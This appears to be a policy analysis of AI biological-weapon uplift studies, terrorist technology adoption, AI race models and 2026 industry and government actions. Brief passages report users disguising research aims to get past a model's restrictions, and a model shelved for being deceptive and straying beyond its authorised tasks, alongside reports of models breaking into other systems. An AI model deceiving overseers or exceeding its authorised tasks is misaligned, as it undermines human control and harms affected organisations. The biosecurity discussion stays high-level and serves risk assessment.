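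In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and scientifically trained members, and it wanted to kill large numbers of people. Its attempts to use biological weapons are not known to have killed anyone, and it turned to a chemical weapon for its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. Its failures suggest that gaps in knowledge and skill can stop even a rich group. This is only partly reassuring, because a good adviser might have caught some of the cult's mistakes.

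Chan and colleagues expect the help AI provides to vary with the attacker. A lone attacker gains information but still has to do the physical work, while a group can divide that work among people with different skills. An insider already has a laboratory and permission to use it. States need less help, but even a small improvement could matter to a programme with hundreds of specialists.

### Tests of knowledge and planning

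The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about how to solve problems that arise in laboratory work on viruses. Chan and colleagues report that the best model answered 43.8 percent of the questions correctly, while virologists scored 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of the experts.

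Novices can use some of this knowledge. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Novices who used language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they sometimes beat experts. The models often did even better on their own, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of using them.

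The evidence that AI helps people plan a whole biological attack is weaker. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 people, and RAND ran an exercise with 15 teams. Neither found a statistically significant benefit over using the internet alone.

Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights ran a much larger trial, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). They asked 527 people with little relevant training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without help from an unreleased model. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Uplift counted as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan with the model and when they used it to improve an existing plan.

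Only the radiological plans met this standard, and Amazon then changed the model until they no longer did. In biology, the experts rated 19 percent of the model's instructions as good as a specialist's, but their lowest average estimate of the plans' chance of causing mass casualties was 2.6 percent. That figure is a judgement, because nobody carried out the plans. A strict threshold can also miss a small but real benefit from using the model.

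Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a later, small trial with novices. It compared the help they got from Beam, Reflection's new model, and from Kimi K3, which anyone can already download. The result was not statistically significant, but a small trial that covers only one pathogen could easily have missed a large difference. The trial also measured only what Beam would add to the help already available. If each new model were slightly more helpful than the last, every one could pass such a test while the help available to attackers kept growing.

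Trained people seem to gain more from models than novices do. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 out of 1 on a planning task with a model and 0.37 without one, though none of their plans was fully workable. In its safety report on the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends that Anthropic support such judgements with more human trials and independent assessments. Anthropic's position is compatible with Amazon's result, because a developer may sensibly add safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

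Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers biological misuse that the company stopped over the previous months. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, these users were also trained scientists, who had got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. One wanted help with a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Anthropic could not determine the scientists' aims, and the same experiment can often serve either medicine or a weapons programme.

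### Novices in the laboratory

The best public evidence about physical laboratory work comes from a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran with partners in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks involved a harmless virus, and staff gave no technical help. All the participants could use the internet, and 77 of them could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

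In one study, only four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be chance. Models did seem to help people grow cells. In that task, 68.8 percent succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further through most procedures. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from 0.74 times, a slight reduction, to 2.6 times.

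The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at such low success rates. Its designers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group to finish the core tasks. At the rate they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial was also easier than real life in some ways, because the organisers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. But a determined attacker could spend longer than the trial's eight weeks.

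### Why high scores and weak results can both be true

A model can outscore experts on a test and still be an unreliable guide for a novice. The best model on the virology test got more than half of the questions wrong. An expert can often spot a bad answer and ask a better question, whereas a novice may spend days following the bad answer. Experts also write the test questions, using the right technical terms and including the details that matter. The novices in the laboratory had to work out what to ask, and 40 percent of those with models never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text.

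Bad advice explains part of the result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. One task began with choosing DNA pieces and a method for joining them, a step that a model could in principle get right by itself. The original trial counted 56 people with models as choosing correctly, of whom only 12 went on to succeed. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, so the success rate in the lab among people with a workable plan was 41 percent rather than 21 percent.

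The higher figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, since those who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, many failures attributed to poor laboratory technique began with a wrong answer from a model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so they think a new trial could find more uplift.

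Scientists disagree about how hard the remaining skills are to learn. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that people confuse basic techniques, which take days or weeks to learn, with the judgement needed to solve unfamiliar problems, which takes years. They think the simplest routes to misuse require only the basics. The trial partly supports them, because more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells. But few completed the full sequence, so people who learn individual techniques can still fail to combine them. Models also help people more when they already have the skills. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* reports that GPT-5, working with a biosecurity start-up, made a standard laboratory method 79 times as efficient.

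An attack fails if any step fails. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a would-be attacker has a 20 percent chance of getting the science right, a 30 percent chance of obtaining the materials, a 10 percent chance of doing the laboratory work and a 20 percent chance of carrying out the attack. The chance of completing all four steps is 0.12 percent. A model that raises the first figure to 80 percent quadruples the overall chance, but only to 0.48 percent. A trial with 153 people could not detect that change, but the change would matter if thousands of people attempted an attack.

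Forecasters seem to reason similarly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift, so they evidently expect other barriers to remain.

Nobody knows what a laboratory trial with the strongest models of late 2026 would find. Reflection says that its laboratory trials are at an early stage. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running new trials every six months and warns that they could overestimate or underestimate the models' real-world effect. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found models were getting better at answering biology questions but still struggled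 to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish.

### Whether biology favours attackers

Amodei fears that attackers have a larger advantage in biology than in software. A software company can send out a fix within days of writing it, but a vaccine or drug can take years to develop, test and manufacture. A contagious disease could keep spreading during that time, so one successful attack could do enormous harm.

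The first well-tested covid-19 vaccines came into use about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut this to 100 days. AI may help, since the tools that could design a pathogen can also speed up work on vaccines and treatments.

Even if a vaccine arrived in 100 days, cases that doubled every week would by then have grown about 20,000-fold. If masks, ventilation and isolation stretched the doubling time to three weeks, cases would grow about 27-fold. Governments can prepare these measures before an attack because they don't depend on knowing which pathogen is spreading. Amodei is right that a cure may come too late, but these measures can limit the damage without one.

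Defenders can also act before anyone releases a pathogen, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, as Kapoor and Narayanan propose. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a design on a computer into a physical molecule. AI makes screening harder too, because the software has often looked for similarity to known dangerous sequences, and AI can design sequences that do the same job but look different. Laboratories can also increasingly make DNA on their own machines instead of ordering it.

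Controls on materials matter more as models spread. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of specialised biological AI tools which found that 61.5 percent of the potentially dangerous ones were fully open-source. Removing dangerous data before training offers limited protection, because researchers partly restored the missing ability in one open model by retraining it. *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (ScholarPeer, 2026) summarises an analysis that recommends nine layers of defence. The analysis argues that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that stopping other states depends mostly on deterrence.

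A contagious weapon also has drawbacks for the attacker. The attacker can't control whom it infects once it spreads, and Kempkey and colleagues point out that armed groups that depend on a local population for recruits and money risk losing its support if they kill indiscriminately. This restrains most groups, but not one that wants to end the world. Amodei's argument is therefore strongest once a contagious disease has begun to spread, and weaker for the many steps an attacker must complete before then.

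### Which technologies violent groups adopt

Most violent groups use much simpler weapons. The terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin explains why in her 2020 book *Power to the People*. She distinguishes closed innovation, in which a state keeps a technology such as nuclear weapons among its own specialists, from open innovation, in which anyone can buy and adapt the technology, as was largely the case with drones. Violent groups tend to choose tools that are cheap, effective, and easy to obtain, use, carry and hide, and these are rarely the newest ones.

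Her main historical examples are dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, and miners and builders wanted it because it was safer to handle than earlier explosives. That also made it practical for anarchists, who soon used it in bomb attacks. The Soviet Union built the Kalashnikov for conscripts with little training, so it also suited poorly trained insurgents.

Commercial drones fit Cronin's pattern well, but pathogens fit it badly because they are hard to make and control. Open-weight models are cheap and adaptable but can't physically hurt anyone by themselves. Cronin's theory therefore implies that violent groups will mostly use AI to make the weapons they already have more effective. The theory is less useful for predicting the rare group that is determined to use a more difficult weapon, as Aum Shinrikyo was.

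### From war zones to cartels

In an August 2026 paper, Kempkey and colleagues studied how such technologies move between conflicts. They asked whether researchers are wrong to focus on war between great powers and pay little attention to civil wars, proxy wars and fighting that involves armed groups. War zones matter because fighters there learn skills that nobody can download, such as how to get past an enemy's defences and fit a new weapon into existing tactics.

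Mexican cartels made five drone attacks in 2020 and 107 the year after. Their total for 2022 was 233, and they passed that in just the first six months of 2023, with 260. In 2025, news reports said that people linked to Latin American cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones. This came too late to explain the earlier growth, so the cartels must have learned much of what they knew elsewhere. Ukraine also reportedly sent about 20 experienced operators and 150 drones to the Syrian armed group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, but the group had been making its own drones since 2019 and the help played only a modest role.

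Precise air attacks used to require an air force. Cartels can now carry them out in a limited way with commercial drones and human skill, without advanced AI. By 2025, Ukrainian units were using systems in which one operator picks a target and several drones coordinate the strike among themselves. Unlike a biology model, which gives advice that a person still has to carry out, this software does part of the attack itself. If armed groups obtained it, they might need fewer trained pilots. Kempkey and colleagues have not yet seen AI spread from war zones in this way.

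General-purpose models may help people write weapons software. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that the misuse Anthropic stopped included work on such software, and that the misuse cases had links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen.

To judge the risk of catastrophic terrorism, Kempkey and colleagues multiply the rate of attempts by the chance of success and the severity of a successful attack. They then rate how likely each factor is to rise as AI improves:

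| Source of help | More attempts | More success | Greater severity | Confidence in the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and technology from war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI-assisted planning | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI-assisted coordination between groups | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

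The ratings follow a scale that British intelligence analysts use, on which "likely" means a 55 to 75 percent chance and "realistic possibility" means 40 to 50 percent. They give the chance that a factor will rise at all, not how far. Because the factors multiply, modest increases in several of them can produce a large increase in expected harm. If the number of attempts and the success rate each rose by half, expected harm would more than double even if no attack became deadlier.

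Experience in war zones mainly makes attacks more likely to succeed rather than more frequent, because training doesn't give people a new motive. AI help with planning could increase both the number of attempted attacks and their success rate. Several attackers and plotters used AI in 2025, but there is little evidence that it made their attacks more effective. The claim that AI could improve coordination is the most speculative. Iran took four decades to build its network of allied armed groups. AI might shorten the routine work of running such a network, but it can't easily replace trust between the people involved.

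The severity ratings are lower because a better plan or pilot doesn't by itself make a weapon deadlier. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the severity of biological attacks if recent studies are right that models help more with biological weapons than earlier studies suggested.

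## How the number of competitors affects caution

AI developers could cause a disaster by training or releasing a system they don't know how to control. Rivalry may make this more likely, because a developer that spends extra months on safety may come second. Researchers have built simple mathematical models of an AI race to work out how strong this pressure is and whether it grows with the number of competitors.

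### A race with a single prize

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

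A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e)s to it. It can also overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ. Overtaking pays if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, or in other words if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore takes as much care as it can without tempting the second team to overtake:

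s = min(1, Δ/e)

For example, with enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses safety of 0.4 and runs a 60 percent risk of disaster. A lead of 0.5 or more would let it be completely safe.

Only the gap between the top two teams matters here, so a distant straggler makes no difference. Extra teams are dangerous because they make a close second more likely. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average lead is 1/(n + 1), which is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. Armstrong and colleagues' formula for the risk of disaster then gives an average safety of:

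(1 − (1 − e)^(n + 1)) / (e(n + 1))

With enmity of 0.5, the winning team's average safety level falls from 0.58 with two teams to 0.33 with five, so the average risk of disaster rises from 42 to 67 percent. These figures are not forecasts, because nobody can measure a real laboratory's capability and safety on a common scale. They also depend on how much a team gains by skipping precautions. If capability varied more widely between teams, precautions would rarely decide the winner, and the race would be safer.

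### Whether it helps to know a rival's position

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even that. Their formulas give these average safety levels for the same example:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Its own capability only | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Every team's capability | 0.58 | 0.33 |

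"Racing to the Precipice" finds that teams are always safest when they know no team's capability, including their own, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind doesn't know when cutting corners would help it win. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk, since it is unlikely to win otherwise. According to the paper's abstract, danger grows the more teams know about each other. That holds when enmity is at its maximum, but in one example with less enmity, teams are safer if they know everyone's capability than if they know only their own.

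Adding teams can also lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 4, the risk would be about 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this version, and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about information because its firms can respond to each other. Two firms earn profits continuously and can speed up, slow down or pause development at any time. Safety research and institutions improve at a steady rate. If the better model becomes more capable than this safety work can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

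The firms race when the risk of disaster is low. When it is high, they can pace themselves to keep up with safety, and racing is no longer stable. At risk levels in between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 20 percent a year if they race but only 10 percent if they pace themselves. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster above 10 percent a year, both firms would do better by pacing themselves together, although each may still be tempted to pull ahead.

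This restraint depends on each firm noticing when the other cheats. Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its best models until release can build a large lead before its rival reacts. In the 2013 model, each team decides only once, so teams can use information to judge how close a rival is but not to enforce a deal. Real laboratories release several models a year and watch one another closely, which is more like Fudenberg and Koh's version. The powerful unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore an obstacle to any agreement to slow down.

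*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that people may overestimate the gains from racing and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, a firm races only because it expects its rival to, so if the firms could credibly check on each other, that could be enough to change the outcome. When the risk is low, checks would achieve little because both firms would want to race anyway.

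### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most intellectual tasks. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms leads the industry as a whole to spend more on speed and less on safety.

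When the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so dropping out would not protect it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls a similar situation the "suicide region" and finds that well-designed legal liability could discourage firms from deploying unsafe AI.

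The number of firms also changes the effect of restricting their resources. According to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the economists work, when there are few firms, extra resources can make them safer because each can put more into both speed and safety. A limit on chips could therefore make a small group of laboratories less careful, even while it slowed them down. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources increase the danger.

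In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) assumes instead that each new laboratory brings its own compute. The model covers a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower laboratory knows more about safety when it reaches each new level of capability.

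A laboratory will accept another month's delay only if this cuts the total risk by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of laboratories. The monthly cost of waiting for profits is r, κ is how much an early arrival improves a laboratory's chance of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's future value that goes to the winner. The first term grows with N because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second grows because each new rival is another laboratory from which it could win the market.

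With Gan's figures for three laboratories, the required cut is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. If a common rule set the same speed for all three, none of them could win the prize by hurrying, and a cut of 0.25 percent would be enough.

| Laboratories | Cut in risk needed to accept a month's delay | Compute spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
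| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that three racing laboratories would spend half their compute on capability. The row for three racing laboratories is therefore an assumption, and the model is useful for showing how the outcome changes when the number of laboratories or the rules change. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead, a common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent, but competition for the prize explains less of the difference. The results also assume that the danger ends when takeoff does.

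Gan finds that racing would stop if every laboratory published all its findings at once. No laboratory could get ahead, and each one's research would advance all the others' models, so each would take the whole danger into account and slow to the pace of the common rule.

Releasing open weights falls far short of full publication, whatever its effect on market shares, because a developer has usually had the model for some time before the release and keeps its newer research private. Gan also notes that published findings would reach foreign rivals, which the theoretical model leaves out. They would also reach criminals. A laboratory that published alone would help its competitors without seeing their work, so full publication would itself need a rule that bound every laboratory.

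### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make firms wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a system now, or test it privately and perhaps release it later. A release reveals whether the system is safe, while private tests catch only some faults. A firm that releases first keeps more of the market but has to pay if the system causes harm.

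Because firms build AI in similar ways, each can learn from the other's release. Suppose each of two systems has a 30 percent chance of being unsafe, and the correlation between the two outcomes is 0.5. If a firm has not yet tested its own system privately, seeing its rival's system work safely can lower its estimate of its own risk from 30 to 15 percent. If the rival's system fails, the estimate rises to 65 percent. A cautious firm can therefore let its rival release first and bear the consequences of any failure.

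Choi and colleagues compare what the two firms do under this competition with what they would do if they maximised their joint profit. When the risk is fairly low, competition can make them release too early, because neither wants to lose the market. At higher risk, both may wait too long in the hope of learning from the other. At very high risk, neither releases early, with or without competition. A race is more likely when the first firm to release gains more customers. It is also more likely when the two systems are more alike, because a firm whose own system turns out to be safe can then expect its competitor's to be safe too.

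These results depend on a firm being able to withdraw a harmful system. A firm could realistically withdraw a closed model but not open weights, and withdrawal would not help if the first failure were a catastrophe. The model behind these results also covers only the timing of release, while much of the danger in Gan's model comes from developing the system.

Choi and colleagues recommend liability that reflects both harm and benefit. If a disaster would cost society 100 times the firm's profit, and consumers gain four times that profit from a safe system, the firm should be liable for 20 times its profit. Liability at that level would align the firms' joint interest with society's, but each firm would still want to release before the other. Where governments can't reduce the advantage of releasing first, they think that regulating releases directly may be justified.

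### An experiment on falling behind

Few experiments have tested how people behave in such a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed 2,888 choices by 338 people who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or drawing the race, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

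Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People took about as many risks when the maximum was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and a separate measure of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns and found most clearly that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. The odds were a little under twice as high. The paper takes its title from the effect of falling behind, but the evidence for that effect is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent had chosen Safe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

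The two patterns are also hard to separate, because players usually fell behind when their opponents chose Unsafe more often. A player who then chose Unsafe more often too might have been trying to catch up, copying the opponent or retaliating. The experiment also left out shared risk, the most important feature of the race models, because an Unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it. The results provide some support for the idea that recklessness spreads between rivals, but little evidence about how people would act if one mistake could ruin everyone.

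### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will have in place as its models become more capable. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing if those safeguards were not ready. The new version no longer promised to pause regardless of what competitors did, and separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take.

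The race models offer a reason for this change. In Gan's scenario, if one laboratory alone slows to the coordinated pace, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is only 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would achieve, because the laboratory's rivals slow down much less. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, as reported by UChicago Harris, competitors do slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, but a promise that a company can revise is not very convincing. A company that wanted more freedom would also have dropped the commitment, so the revision doesn't prove that competition was the reason.

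On 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*). By 12 August it had 1,376 signatories, at least a quarter of them anonymous (Deseret News, 2026). The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, Fortune).

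The letter's signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped word it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model can explain why a company would spend billions on a race and also ask for limits on it, since a rule for everyone would let the company be more careful without falling behind. But the letter asked for the means to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown, so signing it did not require anyone to change their plans.

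OpenAI did briefly act alone that month. According to Axios, Altman said the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. In September OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

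A simple race model would not predict that a company with close rivals would hold back a finished product. Choi and colleagues' model can explain OpenAI's decision to do so if the company expected a failure to hurt it more than the delay. The delay was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, and shelving a release doesn't stop a company from working on the next model.

OpenAI had not always been so careful. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the company's leaders had dismissed internal warnings about safety several months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. The company had much the same competitors before and after the break-ins, so the number of rivals can't explain why it became more cautious. A public failure, with the lawsuits and political attention it might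 bring, is a better explanation.

On 29 September, the day that report appeared, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that these controls work, use an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord has no penalties, though it leaves room for future laws. Basu reports that Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

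Gan points out that the accord does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, so each gains as much as before from speeding up. The accord's audits might still lead them to spend more on safety. If every laboratory in Gan's scenario raised its safety spending from 5 to 25 percent of compute and responded by also raising its capability spending from 50 to 75 percent, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. The risk would fall further if capability spending stayed at 50 percent. Making the accord compulsory would not change what the companies gain from speeding up unless the law also covered speed. The companies might not be able to add a speed limit themselves, because agreeing to slow down could raise antitrust problems.

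The four episodes show that companies will hold back a particular model and will ask for common limits. None shows a company accepting a lasting disadvantage for safety, and none of the agreements requires its signatories to slow down.

### Profit, prestige and security

In most of these models, the winner gets one large prize. Real companies also earn money in second place. Anthropic, for example, had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. Such a company has more to lose from a disaster and less to gain from overtaking a rival, which should make it more careful. But expectations about the future encourage less caution. According to Basu, Anthropic's prospectus described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who pay that much are betting on a large future prize as well as this year's sales.

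Companies could reduce the pressure by agreeing to a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any enormous profit. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that this has the same effect on safety as lower enmity. If firms valued the donations as much as their own profits, pledging half would reduce enmity from 0.5 to 0.25, and average safety with five teams would rise from 0.33 to 0.55. Few companies value donations that highly, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might become powerful enough to avoid paying.

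Prestige is harder to share than money because only one laboratory can be first. Politicians want prestige too. Basu writes that Trump increasingly sees American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. A leader who cares mostly about being first would keep racing even if a windfall clause divided the money fairly. But a company can lose prestige when its models break into someone else's systems, so wanting a good reputation can encourage caution.

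Security may be the most dangerous motive for competing. A company that loses a race can often still sell its products or join the winner, but a government may fear that a rival's victory would be permanent. Amodei's warning about an authoritarian state with lasting military superiority implies enmity close to 1. With two teams and enmity of 1, the 2013 model gives an average safety of 0.33, the same as with five teams and enmity of 0.5. Merging the American laboratories into a national project would reduce the number of competitors, but the gain in caution could disappear if the merger turned a contest between companies into one between two hostile governments.

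## Whether governments or companies decide who gets access

A national project would let a government choose who uses a frontier model. In 2026 the American government began to make some of those choices while the laboratories remained privately owned. Several times it wanted something a laboratory did not want to give, and the outcomes are some of the best evidence about which side has more power.

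### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US armed forces used Anthropic's Claude, but the company wanted assurances that they would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets officials keep a supplier's products out of defence work. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the designation as one of several attempts by Washington to regain control of frontier AI through economic pressure. It makes little mention of regulation.

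Anthropic went to court over two parallel designations that the Pentagon had made under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

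The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Any developer of a closed model has that ability, so officials could make the same argument against any supplier that asks for conditions. The California ruling limits how the government may punish a critic, but it gives a company no say over how an army uses the products it buys.

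The rulings left the original disagreement unresolved. The government could shut Anthropic out of defence work, but neither side could force the other to give way on the company's conditions. Anthropic lost military sales, and the armed forces risked losing a model they had used in operations against Iran. But the Pentagon had other suppliers. RUSI notes that OpenAI and Google stayed largely quiet and sought their own deals with the security establishment. If they had insisted on the same limits as Anthropic, the Pentagon would have had a much harder choice. RUSI thinks the dispute gave allied governments another reason to doubt that American suppliers would be dependable.

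Congress could settle the question by law. UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI* describes a June proposal to limit autonomous weapons and AI surveillance systems. Such a law would bind the Pentagon no matter which company it bought from.

### The first users of Mythos

When Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026, the company itself chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their software. A bank or ministry outside the group could appeal only to Anthropic.

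Developers had decided who got access to their models before. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared it with selected partners first, to give people time to study its effects. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest capabilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Companies have a safety reason to restrict access, but RUSI points out that a model too dangerous to sell also impresses investors.

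The European Union's institutions were not among the first users of Mythos. Ieva Ilves, an adviser to Ukraine's digital ministry, argues in an article for CEPA, a think tank, that Anthropic had rational reasons to leave them out. The EU's AI Act applies once a company places a model on the European market, and regulators would demand documents, risk assessments and tests for a model that can hack by itself. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the first half of 2026, 3 percent would be almost $1 billion. Ilves also thinks Washington no longer fully trusted its European allies with such a tool.

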